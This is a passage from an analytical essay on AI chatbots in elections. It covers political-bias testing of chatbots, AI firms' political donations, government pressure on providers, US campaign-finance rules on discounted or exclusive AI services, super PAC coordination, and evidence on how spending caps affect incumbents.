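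People also disagree about what counts as bias. Both companies treat refusing to discuss a political subject as a fault. Bernard questions this, since a chatbot that avoids politics altogether isn't obviously taking a side. He has a point when the contest is between parties, but refusing to discuss any candidate may hurt challengers more than incumbents, because voters already know the incumbent and may have nowhere else to learn about the challenger. Uneven refusals, such as those in the neighbour-email test, are biased under either view.

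Another approach is to ask users. Research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in popular models, and that a small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral to them. A small change could also add a slant as easily as remove one. User ratings are harder for a provider to manipulate than a test it designs and grades itself. But users may see bias in an accurate answer they dislike, and a company that trained its chatbot to avoid offending them might protect popular incumbents from fair criticism.

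### The companies' own political stakes

AI executives and companies have put a good deal of money into elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their advertising with candidates), said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network wants light national rules for AI instead of strict state laws. Meta had put $65 million into its own super PACs by February 2026, mainly for state races. The same month, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. These figures are from early in the election cycle and are not totals for the midterms.

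Urfi (2026), in *Választási információkat nyújt az amerikaiaknak a Claude*, an article on the Hungarian news site 444, points out that Anthropic is in an awkward position because Claude is supposed to inform voters without bias while Anthropic funds candidates it likes. The same could be said of any provider whose leaders make political donations.

Leading the Future and Public First Action each support candidates from both parties, because they care more about AI policy than about which party wins. A slanted chatbot would therefore be more likely to favour particular candidates or positions on AI regulation than to favour one party. An even-handedness test that mostly covers familiar partisan disputes could easily miss this kind of bias.

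Providers also have good reasons not to slant their models. They can already support their favourites legally with money, while a slanted chatbot could drive away customers and prompt an investigation, and a single employee could expose it. No one appears to have documented a case in which a provider deliberately slanted its model to help a candidate its leaders had funded.

In 2025 Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports the incumbent president, Donald Trump. They gave it as individuals, and Brockman has described his political giving as support for policies that help American AI. But Trump heads a government that buys OpenAI's products, investigates the company and helps decide what rules it must follow.

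### When the government leans on providers

An incumbent government can push an AI provider to take its side by offering contracts or threatening to withdraw them, opening investigations, and defining what it will accept as a neutral model.

In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The stated reason was that ideological agendas, particularly those associated with diversity programmes, make models less accurate. The order doesn't tell companies what their public chatbots may say, and a company could satisfy it with separate instructions for government users. But a government that decides what counts as neutral could treat accurate criticism of its record as bias, and a company that wants contracts might find it simpler to make every version of its model more cautious.

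Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic publicised its work on even-handedness that November, while the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic says it had trained Claude to be politically even-handed since early 2024 and had published bias assessments since February 2025, several months before the order. Political pressure may explain why the company talked about this work so prominently, but it doesn't explain why the company began training Claude this way.

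The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 is a clearer case of pressure. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that today's models aren't reliable enough for such weapons and that mass surveillance threatens basic freedoms. Pentagon officials replied that the law already governs these uses and that a private supplier shouldn't decide how the military does its job.

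On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which can stop military contractors from using its products in their defence work. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was illegally punishing it for its views. In March, a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

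Government officials publicly put pressure on Anthropic, but it is less clear that they had an electoral motive. The dispute was about weapons and surveillance, and neither side's stated reasons concerned what Claude told voters. The pressure could still affect elections if other providers concluded that annoying the administration was dangerous, but showing this would require evidence of how they behaved afterwards.

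The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the investigation had begun that summer and that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The agency says it is concerned about unfair or deceptive business practices. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be expensive and could force the company to change how it designs its models.

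Those changes might be what consumers need, but they would also give an agency led by the president's appointees some influence over the models that voters consult. The timing, a few weeks before the midterms, looks suspicious, but the investigation was already under way, and its reported subjects are ordinary for the FTC. It also included OpenAI, despite Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc., which makes it harder to see as simple punishment for companies that hadn't supported the president.

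The government can also make a model unavailable. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, an archive page by the software vendor Bike4Mind, Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. A campaign that had built its voter chatbot on one of them would have had to switch models less than five months before the election. There is no sign that the directive was related to campaigns, and rivals using the same model would have lost it too. A government that wanted to hurt one side this way would need to know which models that side depended on.

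Threats can work without any formal action. Bernard recalls that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, and Priscilla Chan made a politically neutral donation to help run the 2020 election, and that Trump later threatened Zuckerberg with jail. Bernard also suggests that Anthropic may have put political bias first in its election plans because people saw it as in conflict with the administration. The Present Age's *Trusting Chatbots with Our Ballots (At the Worst Possible Moment)* goes much further, claiming in its subtitle that the administration has spent a year "making sure it controls what the chatbots say". The public record shows that the administration has tried to influence AI companies, but not that it controls their chatbots' answers or has asked any company to help it win an election.

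If pressure did change what chatbots told voters, outsiders could find out by asking the same questions about officeholders and their challengers every week and saving the answers. Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits of this kind to catch covert persuasion. A sudden change after a subpoena or a cancelled contract would be strong grounds for suspicion. But companies update their models often, so an auditor would also need to check whether answers on unrelated subjects changed at the same time. Anthropic has asked three outside groups, including the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, to review how its models handle political conversations. An auditor the company hadn't chosen would be better placed to investigate the company itself.

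## When better AI counts as a campaign contribution

A provider that wanted to help the incumbent could give her campaign its best model for free. This would be illegal in a US federal election, because donated services count as contributions, just as money does, and companies may not contribute to candidates. But a provider that charged the incumbent full price and refused to sell to the school principal would probably break no campaign finance law.

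### Who may give, and how much

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces federal limits on campaign contributions. Its *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) lists the amounts for the 2026 midterms.

| Donor | To a candidate, per election | To a national party committee, per year | To a super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $3,500 | $44,300 | No limit |
| Company's PAC | $5,000 | $15,000 | No limit |
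| Company itself | Nothing | Nothing | No limit |

The primary and the general election count separately, so one person can give a House candidate $7,000 in all. A company's PAC collects voluntary donations, mostly from managers and shareholders, and the figures here are for one that supports several candidates. (State elections have their own rules, and some states let companies give to candidates directly.)

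In-kind contributions count toward the same limits as cash. A supporter who pays $3,500 for the principal's AI service can give her nothing more for that election. Unpaid volunteer work doesn't count as a contribution. An engineer can volunteer her evenings to build the principal a chatbot without making a contribution, even if a consultant would have charged $50,000 for the same work.

### When a discount becomes a gift

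The rule on services is in the eCFR's *§ 100.52 Gift, subscription, loan, advance or deposit of money*, part of the online Code of Federal Regulations. A campaign receives a contribution whenever it gets goods or services for less than their "usual and normal charge". The size of the contribution is the difference:

contribution = usual and normal charge − price paid

If a provider lists a persuasion service at $400,000 and sells it to the incumbent for $100,000, it has made a $300,000 contribution. The whole amount is unlawful because a company's contribution limit is zero.

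Suppose the incumbent pays the full $400,000, and the provider promises not to sell the service to her opponent. The difference is zero, so there is no contribution. This conclusion comes from a reading of the regulation, not an FEC ruling on such a contract, but it fits industry practice. Some campaign technology firms openly serve only one side, and nobody treats their refusal to serve the other as a contribution.

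The law therefore regulates the price of the service but not exclusive access to it. The discount, however, may be worth more to the incumbent than the exclusive contract. At the $3.68 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid, $300,000 would buy about 81,500 conversations. With a two-point effect, these would win over about 1,630 voters. In the earlier example, a better model gave the incumbent an edge of only 150 votes. Even if she could find only a tenth as many people willing to talk, the discount would be worth slightly more than the better model. Exclusivity would matter more if the service were far better than anything else the principal could rent.

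An exclusive contract could also hide a discount, since companies usually charge extra for agreeing to turn other customers away. If the provider would have charged anyone else $1 million for exclusive use, an incumbent who pays $400,000 has arguably received a $600,000 contribution. But the usual charge would be hard to prove if nobody else had ever bought exclusive use of a persuasion model.

Custom post-training raises a similar problem. Suppose the provider charges businesses $150,000 to post-train a model but does this for the incumbent for free. She has received a $150,000 contribution, even though she paid the list price for the model itself, and an outsider couldn't tell from the invoice.

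### Free services and commercial motives

A company that isn't sure whether an offer is legal can ask the FEC for an advisory opinion. The company can rely on the answer, and so can anyone else whose plans are the same in every important respect. In 1996 CompuServe, an early online service, asked whether it could give candidates free accounts. The FEC said this would be an illegal contribution, because CompuServe normally charged for accounts and any goodwill it gained did not count as payment.

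In 2018, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) allowed Microsoft to offer extra account security to what the company called election-sensitive customers, including candidates, party committees, non-profit organisations and their vendors. In *Advisory Opinion 2018-11*, the commissioners accepted that Microsoft had commercial reasons for the offer, since a hacked campaign could do lasting damage to Microsoft's reputation and the programme would give it valuable data about attacks. The offer was also open to both parties. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *Microsoft OK to Help Candidates Curb Cyber Threats, FEC Says*, the vote was 4–0, after the commissioners agreed to put more emphasis on the threat of foreign interference.

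The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, had objected to the reasoning in its *Comments on Advisory Opinion Request 2018-11, Draft A* (2018). It pointed out that Microsoft charged its non-political customers for similar protection. It argued that if protecting a company's reputation is a good enough reason, a caterer could give a campaign free liquor because running out would embarrass the caterer. It also cited research suggesting that technology firms offered campaigns cheap services partly to build relationships with the lawmakers who regulate them.

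That objection is stronger for persuasive AI than it was for account security. Better security makes a campaign harder to hack but does little to win votes, while a free persuasion model would help directly with the campaign's main task. AI providers also have at least as much reason as Microsoft to want goodwill in Congress.

In 2022, Google asked the FEC whether it could let campaigns' bulk emails bypass Gmail's usual spam filters and leave users to decide whether they wanted more. MediaPost's *FEC Gives Google Green Light To Let Political Campaigns Evade Gmail* (2022) reports that the FEC approved the plan four to one. In *Advisory Opinion 2022-14* (2022), the commissioners reasoned that Google gave spam filtering to everyone for free, so the usual charge was zero. They also relied on Google's commercial reasons for the plan and its offer of the same terms to both parties. They warned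 that Google could no longer rely on the opinion if it began charging other bulk senders for such upgrades.

By the same logic, a candidate can safely use the free version of a public chatbot or download an open-weight model, because both are normally free. A provider that gave campaigns a model it normally sells would be in a position closer to CompuServe's. It could argue, as Microsoft did, that free access for every campaign would help it study misuse and protect its reputation. If the FEC agreed, the principal would be better off than she is now.

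An offer can treat both parties equally and still favour incumbents. Suppose a provider offered free AI to every sitting member of Congress, reasoning that members are the most likely targets of impersonation. Democrats and Republicans would get the same deal, but challengers would get nothing. The FEC might say that challengers are in a similar position and must receive the offer too. Its opinions on Microsoft and Google don't settle the point, because both companies included challengers in their offers.

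Commercial motives can also justify unequal prices. The FEC let AT&T charge political committees lower rates for handling text-message donations because those rates reflected factors such as the volume of transactions and the work they created for its call centres. An AI firm could presumably give a bulk discount to a campaign that texts two million people, which will often be the incumbent's, and not to one that texts 50,000.

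The same test makes it hard to use contribution law against a slanted model. Republicans complained that Gmail sent their emails to spam more often than Democrats' emails, and called this an illegal gift to the Democrats. The FEC dismissed the complaint in 2023 because it accepted that Google ran the filter for commercial reasons. A provider whose model argued better for one candidate would probably give the same defence. To defeat it, the other candidate would need evidence of a political motive, such as internal messages, and would still have to estimate the slant's monetary value.

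### What outside groups may do with AI

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld limits on contributions to candidates but struck down limits on what candidates and independent groups spend. The justices thought a donor can still show support by giving a limited amount, while a spending limit directly reduces how much someone can say and how many people hear it. They also thought large contributions could buy political favours, but independent spending was less likely to, because the candidate has no say in it and may not find it helpful.

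*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) extended the right to unlimited independent spending to companies and unions. Later that year, a federal appeals court made super PACs possible by ruling that groups that only spend independently may accept unlimited contributions.

The $300,000 discount that a provider can't give the incumbent's campaign would therefore be legal if it went to a super PAC that supports her. The provider could give the super PAC the whole $400,000 service, or run its own AI conversations urging people to vote for her. A separate ban on contributions by federal contractors, which the FEC also applies to gifts to super PACs, might stop a provider that sells its models to the government, but the provider's executives could still give their own money.

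A super PAC could also build its own system by post-training an open-weight model. It might be better placed to do this than a single campaign. Most campaigns shut down after an election, but a super PAC can work in dozens of races and keep records of every conversation, which it could use to train its next model. Challengers can benefit too, since one rich supporter could pay for such a system. But a super PAC doesn't know what the candidate's own campaign has learned about voters unless somebody tells it.

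### When help stops being independent

If a super PAC coordinates its message with a candidate, the cost can count as a contribution to her, which would be illegal. The eCFR's *§ 109.21 What is a “coordinated communication”?* sets out a three-part test. Someone other than the candidate or party must pay for the message. The message must have a certain kind of content, such as naming a House candidate to voters in her district within 90 days of the election. And the people behind it must have dealt with the campaign in certain ways, such as by making the message at her request.

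Sharing a supplier can also meet the conduct part of the test. An AI texting firm can legally work for both the incumbent and a super PAC that supports her, as long as it doesn't use what it knows about her private plans and needs in its work for the super PAC. The FEC applies this rule to firms that have worked for the candidate within the previous 120 days. Firms usually comply by keeping separate teams for the two clients and forbidding them to share information.

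Separate teams may not prevent coordination if both use the same model. Suppose the firm holds 20,000 conversations for the incumbent and uses them to train a reward model, which learns that renters respond well to her plan for deposits but badly to her record on zoning. If the firm then uses this model for the super PAC, the super PAC's messages will reflect what her campaign found out, even if no employee passed on a secret. The rule covers a vendor's use of information as well as its disclosure, so there is a good argument that this is coordination. The firm could reply that general lessons about persuasion aren't her campaign's plans. It would be safer if it trained a separate model for each client.

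Canvassing may be a more important loophole. In *AO 2024-01* (2024), the FEC told Texas Majority PAC, which wanted to hire firms to canvass voters, that canvassing literature and scripts were neither coordinated communications nor coordinated expenditures. Outside groups can therefore plan paid door-to-door canvassing with a candidate without the cost counting as a contribution. Two watchdog groups asked a federal court to overturn the opinion in May 2026. The Campaign Legal Center's *CLC, CREW Sue Federal Election Commission to Strike Down Unlawful Advisory Opinion* (2026) argues that the opinion lets super PACs take over and conceal millions of dollars in campaign spending.

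If AI conversations counted as canvassing, a provider could give a super PAC its best model, and the super PAC could use it to run the incumbent's voter contact under her direction. But AI conversations may not count, because the coordination rules apply to telephone banks that make more than 500 substantially similar calls within 30 days, and an AI caller is more like a telephone bank than a person at the door. A super PAC could argue that its calls were not similar enough, since an AI can make every call different. That argument would be weak if all the calls followed the same instructions and promoted the same candidate, though the FEC would have to decide.

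### A commission that couldn't decide

The FEC could not have decided any of this during the 2026 midterms. It needs a quorum of four commissioners to issue an opinion or take enforcement action, and it had lacked one since the spring of 2025. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that this was the longest such gap in the agency's history. By December 2026, only two commissioners remained and more than 300 enforcement matters were waiting, about a third of them close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties. The Senate was due to vote on 7 December on two nominees who would restore the quorum.

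The limits stayed in force throughout, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Justice Department can still enforce them criminally when the FEC lacks a quorum. But prosecutors have to prove that someone knowingly broke the law, which is difficult when it's unclear how the law applies to a new technology. A cautious provider might have decided against making a legal offer to all candidates because it couldn't get approval, and the FEC could do little to deter a reckless one.

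The president nominates FEC commissioners and the Senate confirms them, so officeholders decide whether anyone can enforce the rules for their own campaigns. President Trump dismissed one Democratic commissioner, several Republicans resigned, and he didn't name two new nominees until February 2026. This doesn't show that anyone kept the agency idle to help incumbents, and campaigns on both sides could take advantage of the lack of enforcement. Even with a quorum, the FEC often deadlocks along party lines.

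### Parties can now pay the bill

Until June 2026, parties also faced limits on what they could spend in coordination with their candidates. For a House candidate, a national party committee's limit was between $65,300 and $130,600, depending on the state. Even the highest limit would have covered less than a third of the $400,000 persuasion service.

The Supreme Court struck down these limits by a 6–3 vote in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). A party can now buy the whole service for the incumbent and let her staff write its instructions. It still can't accept the service as a gift from the provider, because companies may not contribute to parties. The decision leaves in place the coordination limits on super PACs and other outside groups.

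Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, argued that parties and candidates naturally work together. A donor who gives to a party doesn't control how it spends the money, he wrote, so the donor is less likely to be buying a favour from a particular candidate. Other rules already stop donors from directing large gifts through a party to a candidate, and both parties and candidates must disclose their donors and spending. He also noted that most states let parties coordinate freely with candidates for state office, and that no evidence of corruption had emerged there. He thought the limits had helped outside groups and hurt the parties. PACs raised $15.7 billion in the 2024 election cycle, compared with $2.7 billion for the parties.

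Justice Elena Kagan replied that the decision makes the limit on gifts to candidates easy to avoid. A candidate can form a joint fundraising committee with the national party and its 50 state parties, and a donor can write it a single cheque:

50 × $10,000 + $44,300 + $7,000 = $551,300

The state parties usually pass their shares to the national party, sometimes on the same day. The national party can now spend the money on whatever the candidate needs, including her rent and catering. Kagan argued that a candidate could promise a favour in return for such a cheque without the donor saying where the money should go. She used a presidential candidate as her example, but said House and Senate candidates can do the same.

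At $3.68 per conversation, the $7,000 a donor can give directly to a House candidate would buy about 1,900 conversations, and $551,300 would buy about 150,000. No campaign has shown that it can get anywhere near that many people in one district to talk to an AI.

The decision won't necessarily help incumbents. The law firm Covington expects it to shift spending power towards parties (*Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, 2026). A party that wants to win seats will put much of its money into close races, and half of its candidates there may be challengers. It could train one good model on conversations from all its campaigns and share it with a challenger, such as a school principal, who could never have paid for it. The party would be less likely to share it with her if she were running against one of its sitting members in a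 primary, because party committees usually protect them.

### Can preventing entrenchment justify a limit?

A legislature might want to go beyond existing law and limit what incumbents can buy, or forbid exclusive contracts, to give challengers a fair chance. In the 2026 decision, the Supreme Court repeated that only preventing corruption or the appearance of it can justify limits on campaign money. It defines corruption as a direct exchange of money for official acts, not the influence or access that donors often gain. It also repeated that Congress may not restrict spending to "level the electoral playing field".

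In *Davis v. FEC* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a federal rule meant to offset a candidate's personal wealth. If a House candidate spent more than $350,000 of their own money, the rule generally let the opponent accept individual contributions of three times the usual limit. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that candidates have different strengths, such as wealth, fame or a well-known family, and that voters should decide how much these matter. He argued that Congress would be taking over part of the voters' job if it evened out those strengths.

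The facts of the case support his suspicion. Jack Davis, who brought the case, was a wealthy Democrat challenging a sitting Republican congressman in New York. The rule would have let the incumbent accept larger contributions in the race against him, though its supporters defended it as a way to make elections fairer.

Arizona gave a fixed public grant to state candidates who agreed not to raise private money, and gave them more when privately funded opponents or outside groups spent above that amount. In *Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett* (2011), the Court struck down the extra payments, again by five to four. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that people would hesitate to speak if every dollar they spent brought more money to the candidate they opposed.

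The dissenters in both cases answered that these laws didn't silence anyone. In *Davis*, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the rich candidate could still spend as much as he liked, and that the rule only helped his opponent to be heard. He thought Congress could legitimately try to reduce the importance of wealth in elections. In the Arizona case, Kagan argued that the state had paid for more speech. She added that the law's main purpose was to fight corruption by freeing candidates from private donors, and that courts shouldn't strike down a law with a valid purpose because it also makes elections more equal.

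Kagan's argument is more convincing when applied to AI, at least where a law adds to what challengers can do and takes nothing from incumbents. If Arizona gave a challenger AI credits because the incumbent had bought a better model, the incumbent could still make the same arguments to the same voters. But a legislature could easily design such a scheme to protect its own members, as the facts in *Davis* suggest. As long as the majority's view is the law, courts would probably strike down credits that depend on a rival's spending. A fixed amount of AI credit for every candidate who qualifies would be safer, because the Court did not reject public funding itself.

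In *Randall v. Sorrell* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Vermont's contribution limits, which allowed a donor to give a candidate for the state's lower house only $200 over two years. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in the lead opinion that limits this low could stop challengers from running effective campaigns against incumbents. A well-known incumbent can manage without large contributions more easily than a newcomer can. A very low limit on donated AI services could also entrench incumbents, since challengers need those services more.

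So a legislature that wanted to protect challengers would have to show that its law also prevents corruption. This is easy to show for the ban on discounts, because contribution limits are meant to stop a company that needs a lawmaker's vote on AI regulation from giving her campaign $300,000 worth of AI. It is harder to show for a ban on exclusive contracts at full price. A lawmaker might value exclusivity enough to trade a vote for it, especially if the provider had refused many other offers. But a challenger has no vote to trade, so the argument would at most support a rule for officeholders. The Court also wants evidence, and in 2026 it counted the lack of known corruption in the states against the limits on parties. No one appears to have documented a provider trading exclusive access to a model for an official favour.

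## What spending caps do when persuasion becomes cheap

In the imaginary House race, nothing stops the incumbent from spending twice as much as the school principal, because the US Supreme Court treats mandatory spending limits as limits on speech. About half of the world's democracies do cap what a candidate may spend, according to *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?* (Fouirnaies, 2018). A cap can stop a richer candidate from buying more AI than a poorer one, but it can't make their models equally good. It also restrains campaigns less as persuasion gets cheaper.

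### How caps work in Britain and Canada

Legislators who write a cap have to decide whom it covers, what counts as spending and when the counting starts. The British figures below date from November 2023. The Canadian ones are approximate because they change with inflation and the number of voters.

| Who spends | United Kingdom | Canada (federal) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | £11,390, plus 8p per voter in urban seats or 12p in rural ones | About C$125,000 in a district with 80,000 voters |
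| Party contesting every seat | About £34 million (Great Britain) | About C$35 million |
| Outside group | £586,548 in England, with at most £17,553 in any one seat | About C$600,000, with at most about C$5,000 in any one district |

A British candidate in a rural seat with 75,000 voters may spend up to £20,390 in roughly the last five weeks before the election. A separate, larger allowance applies to the preceding months if Parliament has sat for more than 55 months. The limits on British parties and outside groups cover a full year. In Canada, the main limits apply from the day the election is called, usually five to seven weeks before the vote.

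Both countries count advertising, leaflets and paid help. They also count goods and services that a campaign gets free or at a discount, valued at the commercial price, but they leave out the work of volunteers.

British parties can concentrate their national allowance on close seats. Messages that promote the party but no particular candidate generally count towards the national limit, even if they go only to voters in one seat. A party that put its whole £34 million into 100 close seats would spend about £340,000 in each, roughly 17 times what a candidate may spend there.

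### The egalitarian argument in Harper v. Canada

In the early 2000s, a conservative advocacy group led by Stephen Harper, later Canada's prime minister, challenged the limits on outside groups' election advertising. The limits were then C$150,000 nationally and C$3,000 in any one district. All nine judges of Canada's Supreme Court agreed in 2004 that the limits infringed free expression, but six upheld them as justified in a democracy, according to Canadian Course Readings' *Harper v. Canada (Attorney General), 2004*.

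The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Harper v Canada (2004)* (2012) explains that Justice Michel Bastarache, writing for the majority, accepted Parliament's egalitarian model of elections, in which everyone should have an equal opportunity to take part. Without spending limits, the richest citizens could monopolise the debate and deprive their opponents of a reasonable opportunity to be heard. The US Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning when it said Congress may not level the electoral playing field.

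The dissenting judges thought the limits were too low for citizens to communicate effectively with the whole country. Cheap AI weakens that objection. At C$5 per conversation, C$600,000 buys 120,000 conversations, and at 50 cents it buys 1.2 million. Bastarache's argument still applies at lower prices, since a group with C$60 million could drown out one with C$600,000 if neither faced a limit.

But egalitarian reasoning doesn't justify every cap. Ontario limited outside groups to roughly C$700,000 of political advertising in the year before an election campaign, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Q&A with Leonid Sirota*. Political parties faced no limit for the first half of that year, so they could drown out everyone else. The province's Court of Appeal ruled against the law two to one, relying on what *Harper* had said about the right to vote, and Canada's Supreme Court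 agreed five to four in 2025. An AI rule that restricted unions and campaign groups but not the governing party would have the same fault.

### Whom caps help

Supporters of spending caps say the caps hold back incumbents, who find it easier to raise money. Opponents reply that challengers need to spend more because voters don't yet know them. *Incumbency advantage and political campaign spending limits* (Pastine and Pastine, 2012) quotes two US Supreme Court justices who disagreed about this in *McConnell v. FEC* (2003). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that holding both sides to the same amount of campaigning favours the incumbent. Justice John Paul Stevens answered that interest groups tend to back officeholders, who can already do them favours and will probably win, so officeholders who pass limits aren't necessarily protecting themselves.

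Vermont tried to meet Scalia's objection with a 1997 law that capped spending in a single-member state House district at $2,000 over two years and let incumbents spend only 90% of that. The US Supreme Court struck down the caps in *Randall v. Sorrell* (2006), along with the law's contribution limits. One expert calculated that the contribution limits would have cut Republican challengers' 1998 campaign income by 18% to 53% in competitive races. Vermont's evidence suggested that the limits would affect the average campaign very little, but Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out that an average across all races reveals little about the effect on close ones, where a challenger needs the money most.

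*Campaign Spending, Diminishing Marginal Returns, and Campaign Finance Restrictions in Judicial Elections* (2011) supports the case against spending caps. In races for US state high courts between 1990 and 2004, extra spending lost its effect more slowly for challengers than for incumbents, so challengers would lose more votes than incumbents under a cap that constrained both. The study's direct evidence, however, comes from states with different contribution limits, not spending caps.

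In Pastine and Pastine's mathematical model, the only challengers a spending cap can help are those who get more votes for their money. This is surprising because a cap limits their use of that ability.

The incumbent in the model starts with a lead, and whoever has more votes after both have spent wins. Suppose the lead is worth 1,000 votes, and the incumbent gains two votes for every $100 while the challenger gains three. If both spend $60,000, the incumbent is ahead by 2,200 to 1,800. If both spend $150,000, the challenger is ahead by 4,500 to 4,000. They tie if both spend $100,000, so a cap below that protects the incumbent. A cap somewhat above it can help the challenger by limiting how much a richer incumbent can spend.

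AI could change this result in either direction. If it made both candidates' spending ten times as effective, the break-even point would fall to $10,000, and a $60,000 cap would no longer protect the incumbent. But if only the incumbent had better AI, and it raised her return from two votes per $100 to three, she would stay 1,000 votes ahead whatever the cap. Real elections are less predictable than this and often have more than two candidates.

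### Evidence from Brazil and Britain

In 2015, after a major corruption scandal, Brazil capped spending in races for mayor. The cap was R$100,000 (about $30,000) in towns where the highest-spending candidate in 2012 had spent less than about R$143,000. Elsewhere, it was 70% of what that candidate had spent. Both rules gave the same cap at the R$143,000 line, but the law then adjusted them for different periods of inflation, raising the R$100,000 cap by 8% and the others by 34%. Towns just above the line therefore ended up with caps about 25% higher than otherwise similar towns just below it.

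*Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2017) used this accident to measure what caps do. In towns with the lower cap, 9% more candidates ran, the average candidate was 40% less wealthy, and the re-election rate was 11 percentage points lower. Brazil banned corporate donations at about the same time, but the ban applied to towns with either cap. The *Online Appendix for "Money and Politics"* also compared incumbents who had relied heavily on corporate donations in 2012 with those who hadn't. The higher cap raised re-election rates by 12 to 18 percentage points in both groups.

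These results are evidence against the fear that caps mainly protect incumbents, although the team estimates that incumbents would still be the most likely winners if everyone spent the same. Lower caps hurt incumbents for two reasons. Incumbents found it easier to raise money, so they hit the cap more often, and lower caps encouraged new candidates to run. In the team's simulations, halving a cap of R$100,000 cut the average incumbent's vote share by six points, but by only three if no new candidates could enter. The smaller figure is the better guide for a US general election, which will usually have one serious challenger whatever the cap.

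Brazilian candidates also get free television and radio time, which makes it easier for a challenger to become known without much money. Only 48% of the Brazilian mayors who sought re-election in 2016 won, so spending caps could have quite different effects in a country with safer incumbents. In the published version of the article, Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2022) report no significant short-run improvement in health or education.

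Britain has a much longer record. Fouirnaies collected the spending returns of more than 58,000 parliamentary candidates from 1885 to 2010. The formula for British spending limits treats rural and urban seats differently, and reforms in 1917, 1929 and 1948 cut the rural limits more. He compared how elections changed in the two kinds of seat, adjusting for changes in the number of voters. The three reforms came from Liberal, Conservative and Labour politicians respectively, which makes it less likely that one party designed them to help itself.

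Raising the limit by £100,000 in 2018 prices increased average spending by about £43,000, reduced the number of candidates by about 0.4, and raised the incumbent's share of the vote by about 15 points. Some of the increase in vote share may have come from better candidates winning more easily when they could spend more. To isolate the benefit of holding office, Fouirnaies compared the same people before and after they won a seat. By this measure, the extra £100,000 was associated with an incumbency advantage only two points larger. He later extended the data to 2019, with more than 70,000 candidates, and still found that higher limits favoured incumbents.

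A change of £100,000 is also about five times the whole current limit in a typical seat. If the effect is proportional, raising today's limit by half would add about 0.2 points to the incumbency advantage. Many candidates also spend far less than the limit. The average British candidate spent 75% of the maximum between 1885 and 1911 but only a third of it in recent elections, according to Julia Cagé and Edgard Dewitte's column for CEPR. A cap can still matter in the close seats where parties concentrate their money, but in most other seats it doesn't constrain spending.

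Both bodies of evidence suggest that caps modestly help challengers, at least where incumbents have more money. This evidence comes from a time when both sides got roughly the same kind of campaigning for each pound or Brazilian real they spent.

### Equal money with unequal AI

In the contest formula used earlier, the incumbent's chance of winning is a·x / (a·x + y). Suppose the incumbent spends $600,000 (x), the principal spends $300,000 (y), and better AI makes each of the incumbent's dollars 1.5 times as effective (a). The incumbent's chance is then 1.5 × 600,000 / (1.5 × 600,000 + 300,000), or 75%. A cap of $300,000 would lower it to 60% by equalizing their spending.

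| Spending | Equal AI | Incumbent's AI edge of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent spends twice as much | 67% | 75% |
| Cap makes spending equal | 50% | 60% |

The cap removes the advantage from money but not the one from AI. The cap also has to be low enough to bind. With a cap of $500,000, the principal would still have only $300,000, and the incumbent's chance would be 71%.

A legislature could set a lower cap for the incumbent to offset her better AI. Vermont's 90% rule would reduce her chance of winning from 60% to about 57%. To make the race even, the law would have to hold her to $200,000 while her challenger spent $300,000. But nobody could calculate the right cap in advance, because campaigns keep their test results private and models change every few months. If an incumbent had worse AI than her challenger, the lower cap would add to her disadvantage.

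### The same cap buys more persuasion

Pastine and Pastine point out that a cap limits the "face value" of spending, not its effect. This is a small problem when prices are stable but a large one if AI makes each contact with a voter much cheaper.

Suppose a British campaign pays callers £12 an hour, and each has three real conversations with voters per hour. Each conversation costs £4, so a spending limit of £20,390 covers about 5,100 of them. If an AI caller can do the same work for 40p per conversation, the limit covers about 51,000. In a seat with 75,000 voters, a candidate who previously had to choose a small part of the electorate could try to talk to most of it without exceeding the cap.

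A tenfold fall in cost is plausible when AI replaces paid callers, but less so when the campaign has to buy people's attention. Most of the cost then comes from finding people willing to talk, as it did for Chen and colleagues.

If both candidates get the same tenfold saving, neither gains an advantage in the formula. The incumbent with the better model still has a 60% chance. If only she gets it, a rises from 1.5 to 15 and her chance rises to 94%, even though both candidates obey the same cap. (The formula ignores party loyalty, so the real change would be smaller.)

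In practice, she would run out of willing voters long before she had paid for 51,000 conversations. At that point, neither money nor the cap would limit her campaign. Her list of working phone numbers and her years of contact with constituents would matter more, and a spending limit has very little effect on either.

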